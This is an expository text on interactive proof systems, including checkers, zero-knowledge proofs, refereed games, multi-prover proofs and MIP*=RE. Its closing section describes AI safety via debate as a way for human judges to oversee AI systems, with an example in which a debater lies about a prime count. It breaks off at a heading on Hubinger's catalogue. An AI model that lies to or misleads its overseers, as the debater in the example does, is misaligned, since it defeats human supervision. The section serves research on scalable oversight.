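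The record of this conversation looks as convincing as the record of an honest one. Someone who watched the verifier roll fair dice after each message would have good reason to believe the result, but someone who only reads the record has to trust that the prover didn't know the numbers in advance. A reader who doubts that needs to question the prover again, with new rolls.

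## How much must an oracle know to prove its answers, and how much do we learn?

An interactive proof allows the prover unlimited computing power, and an honest prover may need a lot of it. For example, the computers that solved the problem about Pythagorean triples could never have finished proving the result by sum-check. So a source can know an answer and still be unable to prove it this way.

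Bellare and Goldwasser (1994), in *The Complexity of Decision versus Search*, studied how much a prover needs beyond the answer. It must at least be able to decide the question. They call a proof system competitive if that ability is also enough, meaning that an honest prover can do its part in polynomial time with no help except an oracle for the problem. This limit doesn't apply to dishonest provers, which may have unlimited power.

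Satisfiability has competitive proofs of its "yes" answers, because a prover can find a satisfying assignment by asking whether certain formulas are satisfiable. The same is true of every NP-complete problem. Bellare and Goldwasser showed that it probably isn't true of every problem in NP.

### An oracle that knows evidence exists but can't help find it

Their result assumes that the classes EE and NEE differ. EE contains the questions of n bits that an algorithm can answer in double-exponential time, 2 to the power of c × 2ⁿ for some constant c. NEE contains those whose "yes" answers have certificates that an algorithm can check in that time. If the classes differ, there is a problem in NP for which no polynomial-time algorithm can find certificates of any kind, even with an oracle that decides the problem. The assumption implies that P ≠ NP, but nobody knows whether P ≠ NP is enough on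 its own.

The proof starts with a problem that is in NEE but not in EE. It pads each question y with zeros until it is 2^(2^|y|) bits long, so a four-bit question grows to 65,536 bits. Checking a certificate then takes only polynomial time in the new length, so the padded problem is in NP. It is not in P, because a polynomial-time algorithm for it would answer the original questions in double-exponential time.

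Very few strings are padded questions. There are 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 questions of one to four bits, so, leaving out the empty question, at most 30 strings of up to 65,536 bits can have the answer "yes".

Now imagine a procedure that finds certificates by putting questions to the oracle. We could run it without the oracle:

1. When it asks about a string that isn't a padded question, answer "no".
2. When it asks about a padded question, split the run in two and try both answers.
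3. Check the output of every run.

If the procedure never asks about anything longer than 65,536 bits, there are at most 2³⁰ runs, about a billion, which is less than the square of 65,536. One run receives only true answers, so if a certificate exists, that run finds it. The number of runs grows only polynomially with input length, so the padded problem would be in P, which contradicts the assumption.

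The oracle's answers contain so little information that we could have guessed them all. The problem is artificial and can't be NP-complete, so the result doesn't apply to satisfiability.

Interaction and randomness don't close the gap. Under a slightly stronger assumption, that even randomised algorithms can't answer every NEE question in double-exponential time, Bellare and Goldwasser found an NP problem with no competitive interactive proof. In a similar argument, we simulate both the prover and the verifier, trying every possible set of oracle answers. Soundness ensures that no set of answers makes the verifier likely to accept a false claim.

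### Squares and non-squares

They also suggested a natural problem that might behave like this. A number x is a square modulo N if some y² leaves the same remainder as x when divided by N. Of the eight numbers below 15 that share no factor with it, only 1 and 4 are squares modulo 15.

An oracle that recognises squares modulo 15 can prove that 7 isn't one. The verifier secretly picks a random r, then sends either r² or 7r² modulo 15. If r = 2, the message is either 4 or 13, since 28 leaves remainder 13. The oracle can always tell which the verifier chose, because 4 is a square and 13 isn't. If 7 were a square, both messages would be random squares and the oracle could only guess.

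The obvious way to prove that 4 is a square is to give its square root, 2. But finding square roots modulo a large N is as hard as factoring N, and nobody knows how to factor N just from being told which numbers are squares modulo N. According to Bellare and Goldwasser, every interactive proof known at the time for showing that a number is a square modulo N required a prover who could factor N.

They found a way round this for numbers N that are the product of a small, fixed number of different odd primes. With two primes, as in 15 = 3 × 5, the non-squares fall into three classes, and the product of two non-squares is a square only if they belong to the same class. The numbers 7, 11 and 2 represent the three classes modulo 15. To test 4, multiply it by each of them:

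- 4 × 7 = 28, which leaves 13;
- 4 × 11 = 44, which leaves 14;
- 4 × 2 = 8.

None of the results is a square, so 4 isn't in any class of non-squares and must be a square itself. (The non-square 8 fails this test, since 8 × 2 = 16 leaves 1, which is a square.) The prover proves that these three products aren't squares by the method used for 7. It must also prove that 7, 11 and 2 are non-squares from different classes, which takes six more proofs of the same kind. In total, the prover gives nine proofs of "not a square" instead of one square root. Each further prime factor of N doubles the number of classes, so the method becomes impractical when N has many.

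### Checking a program with its own answers

A questioner who uses a program meets a similar problem, because a program can be right about most questions and wrong about the one that matters. Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, introduced program checkers to deal with this. A checker for a problem is a randomised polynomial-time algorithm that receives a question x and may run a program P on any questions it likes, without looking at P's code. It must satisfy two conditions:

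- if P answers every question correctly, the checker accepts with probability at least 2/3;
- if P answers x wrongly, the checker accepts with probability at most 1/3.

If P is right about x but wrong elsewhere, the checker may do either.

A program is easier to check than a prover, because its answer to a question doesn't depend on what the checker asked before. If dishonest provers are restricted in the same way, a problem has a checker exactly when an oracle for that problem alone can prove both its "yes" and "no" answers.

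Graph isomorphism, the question of whether some relabelling turns one graph into another, has a simple checker. Let A be a ring of six points linked in the order 1–2–3–4–5–6–1, and C a ring linked in the order 1–4–2–6–3–5–1. If P answers that A and C match, the checker makes P find the relabelling:

1. Hang six extra points from point 1 of A and six from point 1 of C, and ask P whether the enlarged graphs match. They do, so point 1 can become point 1.
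2. Hang twelve extra points from point 2 of A, and try the same with the remaining points of C in turn. P rejects 2 and 3 and accepts 4, so point 2 becomes point 4.
3. Continue with 18 extra points, then 24, and so on. Points 3, 4, 5 and 6 become 2, 6, 3 and 5.
4. Check that this relabelling turns every link of A into a link of C.

The different numbers of extra points stop P from matching a marked point with the wrong partner. This example takes nine questions after the original one. If the graphs didn't match, no answers could produce a relabelling that passes the last step.

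If P answers that two graphs are different, the checker uses the coin-tossing protocol for graph non-isomorphism, with P as the prover. In each round, the checker asks P whether the relabelled graph matches the first graph.

The table shows which answers an oracle for a single problem can prove without any other help.

| Problem | "Yes" answers | "No" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Graph isomorphism | Provable | Provable |
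| Squares modulo N | No proof known for every N | Provable |
| Satisfiability | Provable | Open |
| Is the permanent of a table equal to k? | Provable | Provable |
| PSPACE-complete problems | Provable | Provable |
| EXP-complete problems | Provable if replies can't depend on earlier questions | Provable on the same condition |

The permanent has a checker because the honest prover in Lund and colleagues' protocol only needs to compute permanents. It can produce each polynomial the verifier asks for by computing the permanents of enough tables and fitting the polynomial to them. The honest prover in Shamir's protocol needs only polynomial memory, so everything it has to compute can be translated into instances of any PSPACE-complete problem. One such problem is deciding who wins from a given position in Hex, on boards of any size. An oracle that only names the winner could therefore prove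 its answers, although the proof might involve many positions that never arise in play.

The halting problem can't have a checker because, as Bellare and Goldwasser note, any problem with a checker is in NEXP, and so is its complement. Under the same assumption as for interactive proofs, they also showed that some NP problem has no checker.

For satisfiability, the known provers for "unsatisfiable" need some ability to count. In *On Helping and Interactive Proof Systems*, Arvind, Kobler and Schuler give as the best known bound a prover that can tell whether the number of satisfying assignments is odd or even. The proof uses the random conditions of Valiant and Vazirani. If the formula has no satisfying assignments, adding conditions leaves the number at zero, which is even. If it has some, there is a reasonable chance that exactly one is left at some stage, and a lying prover would then have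 to claim that the number is even. Repeating this makes a successful lie unlikely. But nobody knows how to tell odd from even with an oracle that only determines whether a satisfying assignment exists.

*Errorless Versus Error-Prone Average-Case Complexity* (Hirahara and Santhanam, 2022) describes the existence of checkers for NP as a long-standing open question. It connects this to the practical question of whether we can turn a program that answers most NP questions correctly into one that never errs but sometimes outputs "don't know". For certain restricted kinds of conversion and checker, the paper proves that such a conversion exists exactly when such a checker does. A checker for satisfiability would probably need a new technique, because existing checkers for hard problems convert a question into random questions of the same kind, and there is evidence that this can't be done for NP-complete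 problems.

### What an honest proof costs

A prover that needs only an oracle for its own problem may still take a lot of computation to run. Micali (2000), in *Computationally Sound Proofs*, points out that the prover may have to ask about other instances of the problem that are much harder than the one it is trying to prove. He compares this to convincing yourself of a theorem in a few months and then needing more than a lifetime to find an explanation that a reader with limited patience could follow.

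For satisfiability, proving an answer interactively can take far more work than finding it. A modern solver often refutes a formula with 250 variables without considering anywhere near all 2²⁵⁰ assignments, whereas the original interactive proof requires the prover to go through essentially all of them. Czerner, Krauss and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations*, used two provers who can't communicate and reduced their work to roughly the length of the solver's resolution proof times the number of variables. In tests on formulas with up to 250 variables, the verifier needed several orders of magnitude less time than a conventional proof checker, but the provers were about 150 times slower than a solver.

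Micali wanted the cost of proving any statement to be close to the cost of establishing it, and the cost of checking it to be far smaller. He achieved this by weakening soundness. In a computationally sound proof, false statements may have proofs that pass the check, as long as nobody can find them in practice. One construction works as follows:

1. The prover writes a record of its computation in a redundant form, so that a reader who looks at a few random bits will probably notice any error.
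2. A hash function, which turns data into short fingerprints, condenses pieces of this record. The prover then combines the fingerprints in pairs, and the results in pairs again, until only one is left.
3. The prover applies a random-looking function to the last fingerprint to determine which bits it must reveal.
4. It sends those bits along with the fingerprints needed to show that they belong to the record.

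The fingerprint in step 2 commits the prover to a whole record before it learns which bits to reveal. Otherwise, the prover could invent each bit to suit the question. Suppose the redundant form of the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples had 2⁶⁰ bits, about 700 times the original length. Revealing one bit would take about 60 fingerprints of 256 bits each, or less than 2 kilobytes in total.

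A liar can keep altering the record until step 3 happens to select only bits that look right. The method assumes that this takes more attempts than anyone can make, which is a dangerous assumption about a source with superhuman powers. With an ordinary hash function, a false proof is a short string that a verifier accepts quickly, so someone with an NP oracle could find such a string bit by bit.

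Micali also showed that if a special type of these proofs exists, programs for NP-complete problems can be checked in a broader, cryptographic sense. That wouldn't settle whether satisfiability has a checker of Blum and Kannan's kind.

In 2008, Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum designed proofs that stay sound against provers with unlimited power, but whose honest prover runs in polynomial time. The proofs apply to computations arranged in layers, where each layer does simple arithmetic on the results of the one below. The prover states the final result, and a version of sum-check reduces this to a claim about the layer below, and so on down to the input, which the verifier can read. For 30 layers of about a million operations each, this takes roughly 40 rounds per layer, or 1,200 in total, while repeating the computation would take 30 million operations. Theorists call such proofs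 doubly efficient. They help most when a calculation has many steps but few layers, and when the prover can finish it in a reasonable time.

### Becoming convinced and learning nothing else

Someone who sees Cole's factors learns that 2⁶⁷ − 1 isn't prime and how to convince other people of it. A zero-knowledge proof conveys only that the claim is true.

Suppose a prover knows a relabelling that turns graph A into graph B and wants to keep it secret. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson gave this protocol:

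1. The prover relabels A at random and sends the result, C.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and asks for a relabelling that turns either A or B into C.
3. The prover supplies it. For A it sends the relabelling it has just used, and for B it combines that one with its secret.

If A and B were different, C could match only one of them, so a liar would have at least a 50% chance of failing each round. After 20 rounds without a failure, the verifier can be confident that A and B match.

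The verifier could have produced an equally good record of the conversation on its own. It would toss the coin first, relabel whichever graph the coin selects, and write down the steps in the usual order. Since A and B match, C is equally likely to be any relabelled copy in both cases, so fake and real records occur with exactly the same probabilities. A dishonest verifier might choose its question after looking at C instead of tossing a coin. We can imitate that too by guessing which question it will ask and restarting the round if the guess is wrong, which takes two attempts per round on average.

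An algorithm that produces such records is called a simulator. A proof is zero-knowledge if, for every true claim and every polynomial-time verifier, honest or not, a polynomial-time simulator can imitate what the verifier sees. The verifier could therefore work out from the simulator's output anything it could work out after the conversation. Goldreich and Petrank (1999), in *Quantifying Knowledge Complexity*, distinguish three grades of zero-knowledge. The imitation may follow exactly the same probabilities as the real conversation, differ from them by a negligible amount, or differ in ways that no polynomial-time test can detect.

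Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson covered all of NP with the weakest grade, provided that a digital equivalent of sealed envelopes exists. Their proof uses networks whose points can be coloured with three colours so that linked points always differ. The prover shuffles the three colours at random and seals each point's colour in an envelope. The verifier picks a link at random, and the prover opens the envelopes at its two ends. The verifier sees only two different colours in random order. If the network has 100 links and no valid colouring, at least one link must have the same colour at both ends, so each round catches a lying prover with probability at least 1/100. After 1,400 rounds with fresh shuffles and envelopes, the chance that a lying prover escapes is below one in a million.

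Any NP question can be translated into a question about graph colouring. A source could therefore convince mathematicians that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof of at most a million symbols without revealing any of the proof, so they would learn that the hypothesis is true but not why.

### Measuring what a conversation yields

Most conversations convey some knowledge, and Goldreich and Petrank wanted to measure how much. In their examples, Alice, who has unlimited computing power, sends messages to Bob, who is limited to polynomial time. If she sends him n random bits, he receives n bits of information but no knowledge, because he could have generated them himself. If she sends the prime factors of a number he already has, he receives no information in the statistical sense, since the number determines its factors. But he gains a lot of knowledge, because he can now do things he couldn't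 do before.

They consider several definitions of how much knowledge a prover yields. In the one they find most intuitive, a prover yields at most k bits of knowledge if Bob could get the same benefit from a helper who sends him at most k bits. Zero-knowledge is the case k = 0. A prover can never yield more bits of knowledge than it sends, but it may yield far fewer.

If Bob can check the answers, k bits of knowledge speed up his work by a factor of at most about 2ᵏ, as with the hints for universal search. He therefore gains little if Alice tells him the last bit of one square root modulo N. But if he can choose the numbers whose square roots he asks about, as many answers as N has bits are enough to factor N.

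Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff had earlier measured the knowledge a prover gives away by how closely a simulator could imitate the conversation without help. Under their definition, a prover who revealed a round trip through a network half the time and otherwise sent nothing gave away at most one bit of knowledge, and so did a prover who only stated whether such a trip existed. Goldreich and Petrank thought the first prover gives away far more than the second, and Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff dropped the definition from the later version of their paper.

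Fixing the helper's message in advance, as a hint that depends only on the question, doesn't work well either. Goldreich and Petrank describe a conversation in which Alice sends a single bit that Bob could not reproduce with any hint of polynomial length. A better definition gives the simulator no help but requires only a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of its output to resemble the real conversation. Its measure is within a few bits of the one given by a version of the helper definition that lets the simulator fail up to half the time.

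### Knowing a certificate

Lucas's test showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 had factors without telling him what they were, and Cole later found them. A zero-knowledge proof that factors exist wouldn't distinguish Cole from Lucas, so theorists also study proofs of knowledge, which establish that the prover knows a certificate w, such as the factors.

The definition makes "knows" testable. The prover counts as knowing w if an algorithm called an extractor can use the prover to produce w efficiently whenever the prover convinces the verifier more often than it could by luck. The extractor can run the prover, save its state, and return to that state to ask a different question.

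In the protocol with graphs A and B, the extractor receives C from the prover and asks for the relabelling from A to C. It then rewinds to the moment after C arrived and asks for the relabelling from B to C. Applying the first relabelling and then the reverse of the second gives the relabelling from A to B, which is the prover's secret. A prover who only guesses the coin toss passes half the time. If a prover passes a round 60% of the time, it must be able to answer both questions for at least 20% of the graphs it sends, so the extractor needs at most about five attempts on average.

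This doesn't contradict zero-knowledge, because an ordinary verifier can't send the prover back to an earlier moment. The definition is useful mainly for provers with limited computing power, since an unlimited prover could compute w from the claim.

Sometimes the verifier has to prove its knowledge too. In the protocol for showing that two graphs, A and B, are different, a dishonest verifier could send a third graph whose origin it doesn't know and learn from the reply which of the two it matches. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson prevent this by making the verifier first prove that it knows how to get the graph it sent from A or B, without revealing which. The prover's reply then tells the verifier only what it already knew, but the prover's ability to give that reply convinces the verifier that the graphs are different.

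## What more can be checked with several oracles?

A single prover can settle any question in PSPACE, but even an honest prover may have to add up far too many terms. If two provers disagree, the check can be much simpler and needs no random numbers.

Consider questions of the form "Is there a plan to which no objection succeeds?" A plan alone isn't a certificate, because the verifier would still have to rule out every objection. Take the formula

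(x₁ ∨ x₂)(x₁ ∨ ¬x₂)(x₂ ∨ x₃),

which mentions variables six times. Is there a formula that mentions them at most three times and always has the same value? Here a plan is a shorter formula, and an objection is an assignment that gives the two formulas different values. Suppose one source proposes (x₁)(x₂ ∨ x₃). Anyone can try all eight assignments and find no difference, but with 100 variables there would be 2¹⁰⁰ to try.

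A rival source can do that search. If the first source had proposed (x₁)(x₂), the rival could object with the assignment 1, 0, 1, which makes the original formula true and the proposal false. The verifier then only has to evaluate each formula once, on that assignment.

A successful objection is evidence that anyone can check. If the rival's objection fails, the verifier can accept the plan only by assuming that the rival would have found and reported any flaw.

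These questions belong to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer developed in the early 1970s after trying to classify a similar question about shortest formulas. A set L is at level k if there is a polynomial-time verifier V such that

x ∈ L if and only if there is a y₁ such that for every y₂ there is a y₃, and so on up to y_k, for which V(x, y₁, …, y_k) accepts.

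Each y has polynomial length. NP is at the first level, and at the third the planner can answer the objection. Each level also includes the opposite questions, which start with "for every", so coNP is at the first level too.

### Arguments with many turns

Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer showed in *Alternation* that the two sources can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question. In *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, Feigenbaum (1998) describes their model as an argument before a referee. Two players with unlimited computing power take turns writing messages, one claiming "yes" and the other "no". A polynomial-time referee then reads everything and names the winner. The players can settle a question if the one who is right can always win.

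Call the players Pro and Con, and suppose Pro claims that there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ that satisfies

(x₁ ∨ x₂)(x₂ ∨ x₃)(¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃).

Pro chooses x₁ and x₃, and Con chooses x₂:

1. Pro chooses x₁ = 1, which makes the first bracket true.
2. Con chooses x₂ = 0, so the second bracket now depends on x₃.
3. Pro chooses x₃ = 1. The referee substitutes 1, 0, 1 and finds all three brackets true, so Pro wins.

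If Con had chosen x₂ = 1, Pro would have won with x₃ = 0, so the claim is true. If Pro instead starts badly with x₁ = 0, Con can win at once with x₂ = 0, but a careless Con might choose x₂ = 1 and lose. The referee can therefore rely on the result only if the player who is right also plays well.

The usual proof that such arguments cover all of PSPACE uses a dispute about a long computation. Suppose Pro claims that a machine with 100 bits of memory goes from state A to state B in 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Pro names the state halfway through, and Con chooses which half to dispute. They repeat this with the disputed half until, after 100 rounds, a single step is left for the referee to check. If Pro's original claim is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint Pro names, so Con can always make Pro defend a false claim. If the original claim is true, Pro can name the correct midpoint every time.

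In several variations that Feigenbaum surveys, the problems whose answers can be checked are again those in PSPACE. In one, Christos Papadimitriou replaced Con with a player who moves at random. In another, the players write their moves in a redundant form, and the referee tosses a few coins and reads only a fixed number of bits, however long the argument, but still recognises a false claim with probability at least 2/3.

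### When the players can't see everything

Now suppose the referee doesn't tell Pro what Con chose. Pro can still start with x₁ = 1, but x₃ must be different from x₂, so Pro has to guess x₂. If both players toss a coin, Pro wins half the time, and neither can do better by changing strategy. Hiding one bit has reduced Pro's chance of winning from 1 to 1/2.

Hidden moves also make games harder to analyse. When both players see every move, an algorithm can work through the lines of play one at a time, as it can with a single prover's conversations. When Pro can't see x₂, Pro has to choose the same x₃ whatever x₂ is, so the algorithm can't solve the lines of play separately. It can still write out the whole game, which has exponentially many positions, and solve that in exponential time. Gutoski (2010), in *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers*, credits this exponential-time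 upper limit to fast algorithms for zero-sum games.

*A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, 1995) studies games in which players have incomplete information or forget what they have seen. The class coNEXP contains the questions whose "no" answers have certificates of up to exponential length.

| What the players know | Questions the referee can settle |
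|---|---|
| Both see and remember everything | PSPACE |
| Some moves are hidden, but both remember all they have seen | EXP |
| Only the "yes" player forgets | NEXP |
| Only the "no" player forgets | coNEXP |
| Both forget | At least those an exponential-time algorithm with an NP oracle can answer; exact class unknown |

For the EXP row, Feigenbaum and colleagues required only that "yes" win at least half the time when it is right and less than half when it is wrong. A referee can't tell a chance of 0.5 from one of 0.4999999 by watching a reasonable number of games. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian later proved that the class is still EXP when "yes" must win with a chance of at least 2/3 when it is right and at most 1/3 when it is wrong, if the game can have polynomially many rounds. With a single round, the class is PSPACE.

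Refereed games can settle some questions that no polynomial-time algorithm can answer, because P and EXP are known to differ. If the referee's coin tosses are public rather than secret, the games can decide only the problems in PSPACE, according to *Class Description*, a catalogue entry on refereed games.

The referee can settle more questions when the "yes" player forgets, because a player who forgets can't adjust an answer to fit its earlier ones. Replacing the player with several people who can't confer has the same effect.

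### Two provers in separate rooms

Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson introduced the multi-prover model in the late 1980s. Unlike Pro and Con, the provers are on the same side. They may agree on a strategy beforehand, but they can't communicate once the questions begin. Fortnow (1989), in *Complexity-Theoretic Aspects of Interactive Proof Systems*, compares them to two suspects in a bank robbery. If the suspects are innocent, they can convince the police more easily when each is questioned alone and their stories match.

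Suppose they claim that some assignment satisfies a formula with m brackets, each containing three variables. The verifier tests them like this:

1. It picks a bracket at random and asks the first prover for the values of its three variables.
2. It picks one of those variables at random and asks the second prover for its value.
3. It accepts if the first prover's values make the bracket true and the second prover's value agrees with them.

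Honest provers memorise a satisfying assignment and always pass. If the formula is unsatisfiable, consider the answers that the second prover would give about every variable. Together they form an assignment, so they make at least one bracket false. The verifier picks that bracket with probability at least 1/m. The first prover must then either fail at once or give values that make the bracket true, which differ from the second prover's for at least one of the three variables. The verifier asks about that variable with probability at least 1/3, so each round exposes the liars with probability at least

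1/m × 1/3 = 1/(3m).

The formula with all eight possible brackets on x₁, x₂ and x₃, from (x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) to (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃), shows that liars can achieve this limit. Every assignment makes exactly one of the brackets false. If the provers agree on 0, 0, 0, the false bracket is (x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃). When the first prover gets that bracket, it can answer 1, 0, 0, and the verifier catches the lie only by asking the second prover about x₁. The verifier therefore has a 1/24 chance of catching the lie in each round, and needs 325 rounds to reduce the chance of missing it to below one in a million.

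A single prover would pass every time, because it could give any values that make the bracket true and then repeat the matching value when asked about the variable. Two provers could do the same if they could secretly talk.

The verifier should also ask its questions one round at a time. Fortnow gives an example in which each prover receives a random bit and may change a 0 to a 1, but not a 1 to a 0. The provers win if their final bits differ, which they can achieve at most half the time. If they play two games at once, they can win both with probability 3/8, more than the 1/4 possible if they played each game independently. To do this, each prover changes its bits to two 1s unless it received two 0s, so they win both games whenever exactly one of them received two 0s. Fortnow, John Rompel and Michael Sipser had assumed in 1988 that simultaneous games behave independently, and Fortnow withdrew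 the results that depended on this assumption in his thesis.

### Certificates too long to read

For an ordinary formula, the provers could have written down the satisfying assignment. Separate questioning becomes valuable when the assignment is too long to read. A short program can describe a formula with 2¹⁰⁰ brackets by printing any bracket you ask for. The verifier can still pick a bracket at random, but its chance of exposing a lie would be only about 1 in 4 × 10³⁰.

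The verifier is much more likely to catch a false claim if the claim has to be wrong in many places. *MIP\* = RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network in which every point has the same number of links. The provers claim that they can divide the points into two sides so that at least 90% of the links cross from one side to the other. The verifier picks a random link and sends each prover one of its ends, chosen independently. The provers must name the same side if they received the same point and opposite sides if they didn't. If the claim is true, they can pass with probability at least 95%. If no division makes more than 60% of the links cross, they pass with probability at most 90%. These figures don't depend on the size of the network, and the verifier can tell the two cases apart by repeating the test.

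László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund found a way to make any lie about an exponentially long certificate show up in many places. They used polynomials, as in sum-check. MIP is the class of questions that several separated provers can settle, and they proved that

MIP = NEXP.

Uriel Feige and László Lovász then showed that two provers, each asked one question, are enough. Since NP and NEXP are known to differ, two provers can convince a verifier of some things that have no short written certificate. Nobody has proved this for one prover, because PSPACE might equal NP.

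In June 1989, Fortnow's thesis still listed the relationship between MIP and PSPACE as an open question. Later that year, Noam Nisan found a way for several provers to prove that a formula is unsatisfiable. Fortnow recalls that the one-prover protocol came from an analysis of Nisan's protocol.

### An oracle with fixed answers

Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser also showed that several provers are equivalent to one untrustworthy oracle. Any of the oracle's answers may be false, but its answer to every possible question must be fixed before the verifier asks the first one.

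Such an oracle can easily replace the provers. The verifier asks it, "What would prover 2 reply after receiving these messages?", and treats the answer as prover 2's reply. The question includes only the messages prover 2 has received, so the answer can't depend on what the verifier asked the other provers.

To replace the oracle with provers, the verifier has to stop them from adapting their answers to its other questions. If it has 100 yes/no questions for the oracle, it can put 2,000 provers in random order, ask each question to the next 20, and reject if those 20 disagree. Each prover gets only one question and doesn't know what the others were asked.

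The answer that most of the 2,000 provers would give to each question defines a fixed oracle. At most half of the provers would give the other answer to any one question, so the chance that all 20 do is at most 2⁻²⁰. Over 100 questions, the chance that all 20 give an answer different from the fixed oracle's even once is less than one in 10,000.

A single prover in conversation can deceive a verifier much more easily, because it can make up its answers as it goes and only has to keep them consistent with the questions it has already heard. A fixed oracle's answers must be consistent across every set of questions the verifier might ask, and because there are exponentially many of them, a lie can cause a detectable inconsistency in far more places. A verifier can therefore confirm more answers from a source that can't adapt, just as a program is easier to check than a prover.

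An oracle with fixed answers is also like an enormous book that the verifier opens at random pages. For questions in NP, the book can be of polynomial length. Fortnow reports a theorem by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues that every NP certificate can be rewritten redundantly so that a verifier can check it by reading a fixed number of bits. The verifier chooses these bits with only logarithmically many coin tosses and detects a false claim with probability at least 1/2.

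### What entangled provers can prove

Provers in separate rooms might still share entangled quantum particles. Separate measurements on these particles can give correlated results that no advance agreement could produce, although nobody can use the results to send a message.

Ji and colleagues describe a simple game that shows the effect of entanglement. A verifier sends each of two provers a random bit, and each replies with a bit. The provers win if their replies differ when both received a 1 and match otherwise. They can win at most 75% of the time without entanglement, for example by always replying 0, and about 85% of the time with it.

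Entanglement could therefore help liars pass tests designed for ordinary provers. Even stronger correlations would help them more. According to Gutoski, if two provers asked one question each could use every correlation that doesn't carry a message, they could prove only the claims in PSPACE instead of NEXP. But entanglement also lets honest provers pass tests that would otherwise be impossible. The class of questions that entangled provers can settle is called MIP*, and Ji and colleagues proved that

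MIP* = RE.

"MIP*=RE" shows how to construct, for any program, a game that entangled provers can win with certainty if the program halts, and with probability at most 1/2 if it doesn't. If the provers win the game 20 times in a row, the verifier has strong evidence that the program halts. The verifier's work grows polynomially with the length of the program and doesn't depend on how long the program runs.

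The construction starts with a game about whether the program halts within n steps. This is easy to design because the verifier can run the program for that long. Ji and colleagues then compress the game for 2ⁿ steps so that the verifier needs only polynomial time in n. Part of the method is to have the provers generate the questions by measuring their shared particles, while the verifier tests that they do so honestly. Compressing the game again covers 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps, and so on. Finally, they define a game in terms of its own compressed version, and this game covers every possible running time.

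Two provers could in principle use this game to convince us that mxdys's six-state machine halts, despite its enormous running time, but they couldn't prepare the particles in practice. Each compression increases the entanglement an honest pair needs, and Lin (2025), in *MIP^co = coRE*, notes that the amount needed grows with the program's running time.

These provers can't prove every true claim that a program never halts. *The Connes Embedding Problem* (2021) explains why MIP* can't go beyond RE. You can list the provers' possible strategies, with increasing amounts of entanglement, and calculate how often each one wins. If the provers have a winning strategy, this search will eventually find one that is good enough. Suppose there were also a game that entangled provers could win exactly when a program never halts. You could then search for good strategies in both games at once. One search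 would always succeed, so you could decide the halting problem, which is impossible.

The provers could still convince us of some claims of this kind. For example, if Goldbach's conjecture has a proof in ZFC, they could convince us that the program searching for one halts, however long the proof is. But we would learn nothing if the provers lost the game or refused to play, because they might lack the strategy or the entanglement needed to win.

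The verifier needs the gap between winning with certainty and winning half the time. *On the complexity of zero gap MIP\** (Mousavi, Nezhadi and Yuen, 2020) showed that without a gap, the games cover every question of the form "For every y, is there a z that passes a given test?" The Collatz conjecture has this form, since it states that for every starting number there is a number of steps that leads to 1. So there is a game that provers can win with probability as close to 1 as they like if and only if the conjecture is true. But if it is false, they might still win 99.9999999% of the time, so a verifier would learn very little from watching them play.

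The limit on proving non-halting also depends on how we model entanglement. In the usual model, each prover has a separate quantum system. In a more general one, both can measure the same system, as long as the order of their measurements doesn't matter. In a preprint, Lin gives a proof that provers in the second model can establish exactly the claims in coRE, which include every true claim that a program never halts. For some of these programs, the provers would need an infinite quantum system, because otherwise the search through finite strategies would again decide the halting problem. But these provers can't prove every true claim that a program does halt.

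## What do these classes say about answers from AI systems?

A referee with little computing power can settle any question in PSPACE by watching two computationally unlimited players argue. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that people could supervise AI systems in much the same way. In their proposal, two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner. After training, people can ask a system for its answer without holding a debate.

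Suppose a judge asks two AI systems where to go on holiday, and one answers Alaska while the other answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the system that chose Alaska objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The other replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge now has to assess only that reply, and never sees most of what could be said about either place.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

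### Replacing the judge with an algorithm

To see how far debate could extend a judge's reach, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a polynomial-time algorithm and gave the AI systems unlimited computing power. They then worked out which questions each way of training could answer if the systems played perfectly:

- If a system learns to copy the judge's own answers, it can answer only questions in P.
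- If it proposes answers and the judge checks them, it can answer questions in NP.
- If two systems debate for a fixed number of turns, they can settle a level of the polynomial hierarchy, and with polynomially many turns they can settle all of PSPACE.

One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 12 primes below 32, when there are really 11:

1. Alice says that 6 of them are below 16 and 6 are from 16 to 31. Bob disputes the claim about 16 to 31, which contains only 5.
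2. Alice says that 3 are from 16 to 23 and 3 are from 24 to 31. Bob disputes the claim about 24 to 31.
3. Alice says that none are from 24 to 27 and 3 are from 28 to 31. Bob disputes the claim about 28 to 31.
4. Alice says that one of 28 and 29 is prime, and that 30 and 31 both are. Bob disputes the claim about 30 and 31.
5. Bob points to 30. The judge sees that it is even, and Alice loses.

The judge only adds small numbers and tests one number for primality. For the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, the debate would take 100 rounds. But Bob could pick the right range each time only because he knew how many primes it contained, knowledge that the model assumes he has.

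The paper's one experiment used a much weaker judge, a program that recognises handwritten digits from a few pixels. When two agents competed to influence its answer by revealing pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

### Hubinger's catalogue

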